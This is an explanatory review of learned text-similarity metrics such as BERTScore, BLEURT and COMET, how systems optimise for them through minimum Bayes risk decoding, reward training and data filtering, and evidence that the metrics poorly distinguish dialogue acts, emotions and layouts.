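# Learned text-similarity metrics as optimisation targets for language generation

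## What is a learned text-similarity metric, and how do systems optimise for one?

A learned text-similarity metric is a neural model that scores how closely one text, the candidate, matches another, the reference. Researchers built such metrics to evaluate systems that generate language. In machine translation, for instance, the metric compares a system's translation with one written by a person, and the score is used in place of a human judgment of quality. The best known are BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. Developers now also use these metrics within the systems to choose among several outputs, provide a reward during training, and select training data. When a metric is used this way, it is an open question whether a higher score still means a better text.

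### Why word overlap was not enough

The older metrics are lexical, meaning that they count the words or characters two texts share. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the candidate that also occur in the reference, and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate, and chrF compares runs of characters. These metrics work tolerably well when good outputs resemble one another, but good replies in conversation often differ.

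Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. Someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. The reference reply turns him down: "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply accepts enthusiastically and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are reasonable, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

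To test how much this matters in practice, the researchers asked 25 volunteers to rate replies to 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a corpus of Ubuntu technical help. Each conversation had five replies, rated from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the best lexical metric, BLEU with n-grams of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. The correlation for ROUGE was 0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The rating task itself was clear enough, since the ratings from two randomly chosen groups of volunteers correlated at about 0.95.

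Liu and colleagues also tried an early kind of embedding metric. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word or text so that items with related meanings lie close together. These metrics gave each word one fixed vector and compared the vectors instead of the spellings. They did no better, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter. In one example, a user writes that they have never felt sadder and offers to tell the story, and the reference reply is from a friend with all day to listen. The embedding metrics gave a high score to a reply that said "i'm just so happy for you", which human raters marked down. Liu and colleagues suspected that "happy" and "welcome" have similar vectors, and concluded that metrics of this kind mostly measure whether a reply is on topic. They hoped for better results from richer representations of whole sentences and from evaluation models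 trained on human scores, both of which the field had within four years.

### BERTScore, step by step

BERTScore still matches words, but it represents them with contextual vectors instead of fixed ones. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the example reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares two words with the reference and the second shares only one. A metric that compares meanings should rank "consumers prefer imported cars" higher.

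The metric first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pre-trained language model such as BERT, a network that has learned to fill in missing words, then turns each token into a vector. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. The metric then computes the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, it equals their inner product. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$.

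Each token is then paired with whichever token in the other text is most similar to it. Averaging these best matches over the $m$ tokens of the reference gives recall, which measures how much of the reference the candidate covers. Averaging over the $k$ tokens of the candidate gives precision, which measures how much of the candidate the reference supports. F1 combines the two:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

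In a made-up example, a reference has two tokens and a candidate has three. The first reference token has similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 with the candidate's tokens, and the second has 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The best matches for the reference tokens are 0.9 and 0.8, so recall is their mean, 0.85. The best matches for the candidate tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so precision is about 0.77 and F1 is about 0.81. The third candidate token has no good match in the reference, which lowers precision but not recall.

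There are two optional refinements. Inverse document frequency weighting gives rare tokens more influence than common ones. Baseline rescaling spreads out the raw scores, which fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over a million pairs of unrelated sentences to get a baseline $b$, then replaced each score $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$. This makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking of candidates.

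BERTScore needs almost no human ratings. Its embeddings come from a model trained on ordinary text, and its matching rule is designed by hand. The researchers used human ratings only to choose which layer of the network to take the embeddings from.

### Metrics fitted to human ratings

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) goes further and learns the score itself. It feeds the reference and the candidate into BERT as a single input and takes the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that BERT produces for a special marker at the start. A linear layer turns this vector into a predicted rating, $\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v} + b$. Training adjusts both the layer and BERT to minimise the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and a person's rating.

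Human ratings are expensive, and often only a few thousand are available. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained the model on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs before training it on human ratings. To make the pairs, they damaged or reworded 1.8 million Wikipedia passages in three ways: masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, translating the text into another language and back, and dropping words at random. The model learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. The changes imitate the errors of translation systems. None is designed to turn a statement into a question, or a paragraph into a list.

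On the 2017 data from WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, BLEURT's average rank correlation with human ratings of individual sentences was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the best BERTScore variant and 0.32 for sentence-level BLEU. Sellam and colleagues warned of "quality drift", in which a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019 because the texts it scores have changed.

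COMET, a metric for translation, adds the source sentence. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, encode the source, the candidate and the reference separately with a multilingual model, and average the token vectors of each into a sentence vector: $\mathbf{s}$, $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{r}$. They then combine these into one long vector,

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|\,]$$

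where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and differences bring out where the candidate departs from the source or the reference. A small neural network maps $\mathbf{x}$ to a score, and training again minimises the squared error against human assessments. One version learned from the amount of editing that a translation needed, another from expert annotations of minor, major and critical errors. A third variant learned from rankings. It sees a better and a worse translation of the same sentence, and training pulls the better one closer to the source and reference than the worse one by at least a fixed margin. Later members of the family, such as COMET-QE and COMETKiwi, do without the reference and judge a translation from the source alone. This is called quality estimation.

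The simplest learned score compares whole texts with a single cosine:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the embeddings of the two texts. Everything depends on how good the embeddings are. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, found that averaging BERT's raw token vectors works poorly: the resulting similarities had a mean correlation of 0.55 with human relatedness scores, below the 0.61 of older fixed word vectors. They fine-tuned BERT on about a million sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the figure rose to 0.75. The method is also fast, since each text needs encoding only once. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 5 seconds instead of 65 hours.

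The training pairs determine what the model treats as similar. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych trained the model to place sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article close together, so similarity meant shared subject matter. In another, on arguments about topics such as gun control, two texts counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason.

### Three ways to optimise for a score

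**Choosing among samples.** A language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and something has to pick one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead looks for the output with the highest expected utility, where the utility $u$ is usually a similarity metric. For an input $x$,

$$y^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(h, Y)\big]$$

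There is no human reference at this stage, so the model's own distribution supplies the texts to compare with. Nobody can sum over all possible outputs, and Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, study a practical substitute: draw $N$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ and estimate the expected utility of each candidate as its average similarity to them,

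$$\hat{\mu}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u\big(h, y^{(n)}\big)$$

The samples act as pseudo-references, and the system selects the candidate with the highest average utility. If $u$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the exact rule returns the most probable output. If $u$ gives partial credit for similarity, the rule returns something close to many probable outputs, which protects against an anomalous output that happens to have a high probability, such as an empty translation.

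The number of metric evaluations grows with the square of the number of samples, so choosing one output from 405 samples takes 164,025 evaluations. Eikema and Aziz reduce this number by comparing a large pool of candidates with a smaller set of pseudo-references, or by first discarding weak candidates with a faster metric. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, also recommend separating the two sets, because the pseudo-references should represent the whole distribution while the candidates should come from its higher-quality part. They also show that self-consistency, in which a model answers a question many times and returns the most frequent answer, is a form of MBR. With a reference-free metric, a system can simply score each candidate once and return the one with the highest score.

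**Training on the score.** Selection leaves the model as it was. Minimum risk training changes it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, define the risk as the expected loss over the training data,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{y} P\big(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta\big)\, \Delta\big(y, y^{(s)}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y^{(s)}$ is the reference for source sentence $x^{(s)}$, and the loss $\Delta$ is the negative of a metric. In their illustration three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83, so training moves probability towards the candidate that the metric scores best. The gradient passes only through the model's probabilities,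 which means that $\Delta$ can be any function at all, even a count of matching words. In practice the inner sum runs over a sample, and 100 candidates per sentence were enough. Shen and colleagues used BLEU; *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) covers what happens with learned metrics in its place.

Reinforcement learning has the same aim with the sign reversed, maximising the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(y)]$ over the model's own outputs. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) used COMET and COMET-QE as rewards with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Much recent work uses GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for each input and reinforces those that score above the rest of the group. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model trained with GRPO. Its reward combines XCOMET-XXL,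 a larger relative of COMET, with a language model's score, a reward for correct terminology and a penalty for repetition.

The practice has spread beyond translation. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards a character's lines according to their BERTScore F1 against a reference answer, and *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU or BERTScore as the reward for training models to follow general instructions. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) combines the two approaches by using the MBR average as the training reward, so the trained model needs to generate only one output. Systems can also use a metric to choose pairs of better and worse outputs for training, although in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) pairs chosen by BERTScore did not improve the texts.

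**Filtering training data.** Before training starts, developers score a large pool of existing sentence pairs, usually with a reference-free metric, and keep the best for training. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, kept 80,000 examples out of 10 million. Ramos and colleagues tried subsets of several sizes from an English–German collection of 4.5 million pairs, and results got worse once the subset grew beyond 500,000. Scoring this many pairs takes a lot of compute, so *There's no Data Like Better Data* (2023) scored each pair only from English into the foreign language and used the result for both directions. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), on African languages, suggests that this shortcut worsens results and that pairs should be scored in the direction of training. Filtering in that paper gave consistent but moderate gains over random selection.

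The three methods differ in how far they can take a model from its usual output. MBR can only return a text the model has already sampled, and a filter can only keep texts that already exist. Training on the score has no such limit, because it keeps moving the model towards texts that score well, including ones the model would almost never have produced before.

### Two uses, two kinds of validity

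The cheerful reply to the sad message was roughly on topic but had the wrong emotion. Response form is what kind of response a text is, apart from its topic. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, study three aspects of it. The dialogue act is what an utterance does in the conversation: inform, ask, direct, or commit the speaker to something. The emotion is one of six basic ones, such as anger or sadness. The layout is a single sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table. In their example, two colleagues have agreed to hold a lab retreat in the mountains. The next remark could praise the outdoor activities there, ask what the other person looks forward to, tell them to look up venues, or offer to make the arrangements. All four are on topic, but an offer and an instruction give the work to different people. Experiments have to show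 whether the metrics detect such differences.

A score is valid for a given use to the degree that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. An evaluator who compares systems with a similarity metric concludes that one system's outputs are better on average than another's. A developer who optimises for the metric relies on a stronger claim, that the highest-scoring output the system could produce is a good one.

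The usual evidence for a metric is its correlation with human ratings, which bears mainly on the first claim. One reason is that a system's score is a mean over a whole test set, so many errors on single sentences cancel out. Across 16 German-to-English systems, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between BERTScore and human judgments, although BLEU reached 0.971 on the same systems. MBR and reinforcement learning act on the scores of individual outputs, where errors don't average out and agreement with human ratings is much weaker. For English-to-German translations, the best version of COMET had a rank correlation of 0.427 at the level of single sentences. By the formula that Rei and colleagues use, this means the metric put about 71 of every 100 pairs in the same order as the human raters, compared with 50 by chance. The test leaves out pairs whose human scores differ by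 25 points or less, which are harder to order.

A metric's correlation with human judgements also depends on the texts used to measure it. The 2019 BERTScore paper tested the metric on systems from 2018, which could not have been tuned to raise it. Optimisation searches for the highest-scoring texts, and a text can score highly because it is good or because the metric overrates it. The harder the search, the more overrating matters, which is one version of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work on COMET, a metric that is not very sensitive to names and numbers, in which MBR with COMET produced more errors in names and numbers.

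The correlations still have some value to a developer, because a metric unrelated to human judgment would be a hopeless target. In translation, the better metrics have been useful targets. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which human raters preferred output from metric-guided decoding to output from greedy decoding. But translation is a favourable case. The source sentence largely determines the form of the output, since a question must be translated as a question and a list as a list. The candidates in a translation test therefore seldom differ in form, and a metric could ignore form and still correlate well with the ratings. A chatbot's samples for a single prompt, however, may include a question, an apology and a list of instructions.

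## Can these metrics tell a question from a statement, or anger from sadness?

These metrics can make such distinctions only to a limited extent. Scores usually fall when a text changes form, such as from a question to a statement, but often by less than they fall after a harmless rewording. When optimising a score, how the two drops compare matters more than the size of either, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate may get one that reuses the reference's words in the wrong form over one that has the right form but different wording.

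### Dialogue acts

Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write single lines for dialogue systems. The model's input named a dialogue act and the facts to express. The researchers compared its output with lines written or spoken by people, using BLEURT and LaBSE. LaBSE is a sentence-embedding model, and its score is the cosine between two sentence vectors. These examples come from a virtual health coach:

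| Reference | Model's output | BLEURT | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's your favourite fish to cook?" | "Do you like to cook fish?" | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 91 expressions of agreement, such as "Absolutely" | "Sure." | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 25 greetings, such as "Good morning" | "Hello!" | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| "Let's talk about travel." | Five lines, such as "We will travel together" | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Vázquez and Torres count the line about cooking fish as a success, and both metrics score it highly. But the intended act was an open question, and the output is a yes/no question, which a user can answer without naming any fish. "Sure." is a good way to agree, yet BLEURT gives it 0.09. Vázquez and Torres suggest that BLEURT is responding to shades of emphasis among the 91 references. A simpler explanation is that very short replies share no wording and give the metric little else to compare. One example isn't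 enough to show which explanation is right. The two outputs are also never scored against the same reference, so the gap between their scores isn't in itself a ranking error.

The last row is evidence in the metrics' favour. The reference proposes a topic, none of the five lines does, and the scores are low. Another version of the model produced "Let's talk about travel", "Let's talk about travelling" and one wrong line, and its averages were 0.69 and 0.78. But the two correct lines are almost word-for-word copies of the reference, so the example doesn't show whether the metrics are sensitive to the act or only to the wording.

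Averages over whole datasets are more informative. Vázquez and Torres trained one version of the model on the act and the facts alone, and another on inputs that also included a sample line with the same act. A separate classifier identified the act of each output. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, accuracy on the intended act was 86% for the first version and 52% for the second, but BLEURT fell only from 0.60 to 0.57 and LaBSE from 0.68 to 0.66. On ViGGO, a set of lines about video games, act accuracy fell from 99% to 65%, BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.58 and LaBSE from 0.82 to 0.73. Part of these modest drops in BLEURT and LaBSE is due to missing facts, because the second version left out more of the required facts, especially on ViGGO. The MultiWOZ accuracy figures need some caution because its lines often combine several acts, so some of the errors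 may be partial, and because the classifier reached only 85% on lines that people had written.

The metrics can also give low scores to texts that perform the same dialogue act. MultiWOZ has 5,394 reference lines for saying goodbye, including "Thanks for using our system today!" and "You have a good day too." The average LaBSE score on this dataset fell as the number of references for an input grew, because the references had less in common with each other.

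In *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*, Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) approach the same problem through content. They begin with the developer, age rating and excellent reviews of the game *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*. A speaker can use these facts to give an opinion, to recommend the game to a friend who likes that developer, or simply to describe it, and each use takes the conversation in a different direction.

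Their system needed to rank candidate lines without a human reference, so the researchers strung the facts together as a substitute: the game's name, "excellent", the developer, the age rating. They then measured how well similarity to this string predicted semantic accuracy, the share of facts that a line expresses correctly. The correlations for video games, laptops and televisions were 0.38, 0.17 and 0.26 for BLEURT, and 0.20, 0.04 and 0.26 for BERTScore F1. BLEU's were close to zero on all three. Beyond-BLEU, another learned similarity score, did best, with 0.52, 0.32 and 0.45. These figures concern content, so they are only indirect evidence about form, but they show that the scores are noisy measures even of facts, which they should measure best.

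The ranking results are more direct evidence about form. For each of 360 video-game inputs, the system produced ten candidates, and on average 84% of them had the right dialogue act. When Ramirez and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest Beyond-BLEU score, which measures content similarity, only 78% of the choices had the right act, worse than choosing at random. Adding a dialogue-act classifier to the ranking raised the figure to 100%. This is a somewhat unfair test of the metric, because it compared the candidates with a string of facts, which has no dialogue act to match. Ranking by similarity alone caused no such drop for laptops and televisions, but at least 96% of those candidates already had the right act. Eikema and colleagues later tested selection on 3,000 contexts with deliberately varied forms. The text they selected using standard metrics was the best of its own form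 in fewer than half of the cases.

### Emotion

The most direct tests of emotion come from translation, where a flipped sentiment can be a serious error. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, took 100 restaurant reviews and edited each in four ways. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless edit changed "us" to "him", and the critical edit changed "horrible" to "nice". A third version had both changes, and a fourth was nonsense. If a metric tracked sentiment, the critical edit would lower the score much more than the harmless one. The average scores for these two edits differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on all three metrics. BERTScore gave the reviews with flipped sentiment an average of 0.85, though it scored the nonsense versions much lower.

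In the same study, BERTScore wrongly ranks a candidate that reverses the emotion above one that preserves it. One reference tweet marvels at an "amount of happiness", and a version that replaces "happiness" with "anger" scores 0.89. Another reference reads "Sweetie like clouds, always fill me with joy." A translation that begins "My love is like clouds" and keeps the rest scores 0.52, although the annotators found no error of sentiment in it. The two candidates again have different references, but the contrast shows that rewording a text can lower the score much more than reversing its emotion.

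The metrics did better on real translation errors. Saadany and Orăsan also collected 1,700 tweets, ran them through Twitter's translation system and had native speakers mark where the sentiment was lost. For tweets originally in English, average BERTScore fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose. For Arabic and Spanish tweets translated into English, the gap between correct and incorrect translations was about 8 points. One likely reason for the difference from the edited reviews is that a real mistranslation seldom changes only one word, so a metric can respond to the other errors without responding to the emotion. But individual scores varied widely, and some translations with a critical error still scored well.

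These tests change what a text says about an emotion. A chatbot's reply can have the wrong tone without containing any emotion word, as when it answers a complaint with a cheerful fact. Researchers on empathetic chatbots therefore often measure emotion separately. *Empathetic Response in Audio-Visual Conversations Using Emotion Preference Optimization and MambaCompressor* (Kim, Park and Ro, 2024) defines an EmotionScore, the cosine between the embeddings of the reply and the reference. Other similarity scores use the same calculation, but the embeddings here come from a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained to classify emotions.

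BERTScore and EmotionScore can disagree. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted emotional conversations, GPT-4o and a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal BERTScores, 0.868 and 0.864, but their EmotionScores were 0.369 and 0.503. When Kim and colleagues added a component that compresses the conversation history, BERTScore rose from 0.864 to 0.881 while EmotionScore fell from 0.503 to 0.484. EmotionScore is limited by what its emotion classifier can distinguish, and it assumes that a good reply has the same emotion as the reference.

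Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, reject that assumption. They note that reassurance, gentle concern and a cautious question may all be suitable replies to the same message, and they treat the reference as one plausible continuation among several. Their main evidence is 800 blind comparisons by 20 human raters, and they use BERTScore only to check closeness to the reference. The eight systems in the study had BERTScores between 0.619 and 0.652. These scores partly agreed with the human comparisons, in which the two lowest-scoring systems lost most clearly to the researchers' own system. But the system with the BERTScore closest to theirs (0.649 against 0.652) won more of its comparisons against their system than it lost, though too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers also measure whether a reply has the emotional stance that their system planned for it, but they treat this as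 an internal check because it relies on the same model that does the planning.

### Layout

A metric can respond to layout only if its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, preserves that layout. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend running BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks as tokens. BERT's tokenizer, which the original BLEURT uses, treats line breaks as spaces and then discards them. The tokenizer of XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model inside COMET, also turns line breaks into spaces. The original BLEURT and COMET therefore give the same score to two texts that differ only in their line breaks. All three tokenizers do keep visible marks such as hyphens, asterisks and the vertical bars of a table.

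Even when a metric keeps layout marks, they may have little influence on the score. Suppose someone turns a 60-token paragraph into a five-item list, which adds five line breaks and five hyphens. If the original 60 tokens each match the reference paragraph at 0.95 and the ten new ones only at 0.70, recall stays at 0.95 and precision falls to 0.91, so F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.93. These numbers are invented, and a real list would also shift the contextual vectors of the words around each mark. But the marks themselves have a small effect because they are few, and replacing several words with synonyms could easily lower F1 by as much.

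The closest published tests cover punctuation and word order. *DEMETR* (2022) damages translations in controlled ways and compares each drop in score with the drop for an empty translation. The score from COMET-QE, a reference-free metric, barely changed when the final punctuation mark was removed. That is a minor error in translation, but in conversation a question mark may be the only difference between the question "You booked the venue?" and the statement "You booked the venue."

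*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) reports similar tests on metrics that score a reply against the preceding conversation instead of a reference. One of these metrics combines BERT's token vectors by taking the largest value in each dimension, which discards their order. It accepted 94% of good replies, and 80% of the same replies with their words in reverse order. The paper's own metric, a BERT model further trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, did better, with its acceptance rate falling from 88% to 60% when the words were reversed. But it also accepted 60% of replies reduced to their nouns, which keep the topic but lose the dialogue act entirely. None of these tests turns a paragraph into a list or a table, so the size of that effect can only be inferred from how the metrics work.

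### The same weakness in content

Metrics can also miss small changes in content. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares the drop in a metric's score after a controlled edit with the drop in human ratings. When the task was to describe structured data in words, most metrics failed to detect added random text or missing names, although the names often carried the most important information. No metric detected every kind of edit, and metrics with good overall correlations still failed on simple ones.

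*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) includes a search for edits that damage a text without lowering its BERTScore. Some edits raised the score. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised it by 0.28%, and changing "This is waiting" to "These is waiting" raised it by 0.52%. Several other metrics fell sharply on the edited texts. When the researchers tried to turn such edits into general rules, the rules worked against BERTScore on only some of the texts. The examples are therefore worst cases and little evidence of how BERTScore treats a typical edit, but a search for high scores tends to find such cases.

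*DEMETR* found a similar gap in COMET-QE, which seemed insensitive to changes of gender and number, even though these can be critical translation errors. This fits the earlier finding that MBR decoding with COMET produced more errors in names and numbers.

There is also evidence that large changes of meaning do affect the scores. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) uses one minus a rescaled BERTScore to measure how much a model's answers vary. Before relying on this measure, the researchers altered texts in several ways and found that changes of meaning generally moved the score the most. Together, the tests suggest that the metrics have trouble with small changes in wording that greatly alter the meaning, such as a wrong number or a statement turned into a question.

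### Why changes of form cost so little

BERTScore can miss the difference between a question and a statement partly because its matching rule has no term for word position. "You can book the venue." and "Can you book the venue?" contain the same words, so every word has an exact counterpart. Word order affects the score only through the words' contextual vectors, which differ somewhat because the surrounding words differ. The score averages over all tokens, so any one difference changes the score less in a longer text.

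A second cause is that opposites such as "great" and "terrible" have similar vectors, because language models learn what a word means from its contexts and opposites occur in similar ones. Saadany and Orăsan blame this for the high scores of reviews with flipped sentiment. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) also finds that nouns of opposite sentiment have nearby vectors, and reports a score of 0.85 for a translation that reverses the sentiment of the original.

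Sentence embeddings probably add to the problem. Developers often train them to place paraphrases or translations close together and unrelated sentences far apart. Unrelated sentences usually differ in topic, so a model can do well at this task by relying on topic, and the training does little to make it separate a question from a statement on the same subject.

The underlying networks can learn to recognise form when given labels for it, which the similarity metrics didn't have, so the limitation doesn't come from the networks themselves. Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to identify the dialogue acts of lines about video games, and it reached an average F1 of 0.97 over ten classes. (F1 combines precision and recall for each act.) Kim and colleagues measured emotion with a network from the same family as the one BERTScore uses.

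Metrics trained on human ratings sometimes judge content better than metrics that aren't. Vázquez and Torres describe an output about a skateboarding game that gives the age rating twice, the second time as the meaningless "t (for physical)". LaBSE, which was not trained on human ratings, scored it 0.92, while BLEURT, which was, scored it 0.61. But a metric can learn from ratings only about differences that the rated texts contain, and BLEURT and COMET were trained mainly on translations, which seldom differ in form.

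Data for other tasks often has the same gap. Ramirez and colleagues list six widely used datasets for generating text from structured data, including E2E and ToTTo, in which every text only informs the reader. They suspect that this is why earlier work neither controlled nor checked the dialogue act. Validating a metric on these datasets would not reveal that it ignores dialogue acts.

### Scores in a narrow range

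Differences of form are also hard to detect because the scores lie so close together. Sai and colleagues tested BERTScore on a dataset with five suitable replies to each of 19,000 conversations, plus random replies from other conversations. BERTScore almost always scored both suitable and random replies above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. ADEM, a metric trained for dialogue, scored nearly everything close to 0.5.

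With a single reference and the best cut-off found, BERTScore distinguished suitable replies from random ones 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 69% with several references, and a BERT model fine-tuned to compare replies with a reference reached 73%. The random replies were usually on a different topic, which should make them much easier to detect than replies with the right topic but the wrong form.

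Compression doesn't change which candidate scores highest, though. Baseline rescaling spreads the scores out but keeps their order, so it can't correct a ranking that puts the wrong form first.

Compression matters more when people read the scores or set a threshold. With some embedding models, an unrelated text can get a BERTScore of nearly 0.85, so a score of 0.85 doesn't necessarily show strong agreement. Scores from different studies may also not be comparable, because their range depends on the embedding model and on whether the researchers rescaled them. The eight systems in *EmoStance* score around 0.63 and those in the study by Kim and colleagues mostly around 0.85, but this difference doesn't show which replies are better.

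Most of this evidence concerns metrics from 2019 to 2022. The two studies from 2026 still use BERTScore, BLEURT and LaBSE, so their results describe current practice but do not show whether newer metrics handle form better.

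## How can maximising average similarity select an answer in the wrong form?

A metric can separate forms fairly well and still lead MBR to select an answer in the wrong form. MBR scores each candidate by its average similarity to all the samples, so a text that is moderately similar to everything can score higher than one that is very similar to others of its own form.

Eikema and colleagues give an example from customer service. A customer writes that a new Wi-Fi router drops the connection every hour and that they have deadlines today. The prompt tells the model to reply with either a step-by-step fix or a draft email requesting a replacement, and adds "Pick one format only." The candidates are two lists of instructions, three emails, and one answer that mixes both formats. The mixed answer suggests three quick fixes, offers one line to send to the store, and ends "Hope one of these helps!"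 MBR with BLEURT selects it, although it breaks the instruction and is worse than the other candidates both as a fix and as an email. Both lists have five steps, and all three emails have a subject line and an order number, which the mixed answer lacks.

### Splitting the average by form

Suppose that each sample has a form $s$, and that form $s$ has probability $P(s \mid x)$ under the model. The expected utility of a candidate $h$ is then a sum over forms, each weighted by its probability:

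$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(h, Y)\big] = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(h, Y) \mid s\big]$$

For a candidate of form $a$, it helps to separate that form from the rest. Let $p_a$ be the share of samples with form $a$, $W(h)$ the candidate's average similarity to those samples, and $C(h)$ its average similarity to all the others. Then

$$\mu(h) = p_a\, W(h) + (1 - p_a)\, C(h)$$

To find the most typical email, one would rank the emails by $W$ alone. MBR ranks them by $\mu$. The difference between two candidates of the same form is

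$$\mu(h) - \mu(h') = p_a\big[W(h) - W(h')\big] + (1 - p_a)\big[C(h) - C(h')\big]$$

If $C$ is the same for every email, the last term is zero, and comparisons with other forms don't change how the emails rank. Only a constant $C$ guarantees this. If $C$ varies, an email can score higher by resembling a list.

Suppose 60% of the samples are emails and 40% are lists. Email A has an average similarity of 0.72 to the emails and 0.28 to the lists, while email B has 0.68 and 0.36. A is the more typical email, but its overall average is 0.544 and B's is 0.552, so MBR selects B.

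The smaller a form's share $p_a$, the more the other forms matter. With four equally common forms, $p_a$ is 0.25, and differences in $C$ count three times as much as differences in $W$. With six forms, they count five times as much. In translation, nearly all samples share one form, so $p_a$ is close to 1 and the problem almost disappears.

### Why the mixed answer wins

Some invented similarities show how the router result can come about. Let two texts of the same form have a similarity of 0.70, a list and an email 0.30, and the mixed answer 0.60 with any other text. Leaving out each text's comparison with itself, every candidate has five comparisons:

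| Candidate | Against lists | Against emails | Against the mixed answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction list | 1 × 0.70 | 3 × 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Email | 2 × 0.30 | 2 × 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mixed answer | 2 × 0.60 | 3 × 0.60 | none | 0.60 |

The mixed answer is selected although it is never the closest match to another answer. Every email is closer to the other emails than to the mixed answer, and each list is closer to the other list. But the emails' low similarity to the lists lowers their averages, while the mixed answer isn't very dissimilar to any answer. Including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself would add the same amount to every total, so the order wouldn't change. A utility that only checked whether two texts had the same form would select an email, because emails are the largest group.

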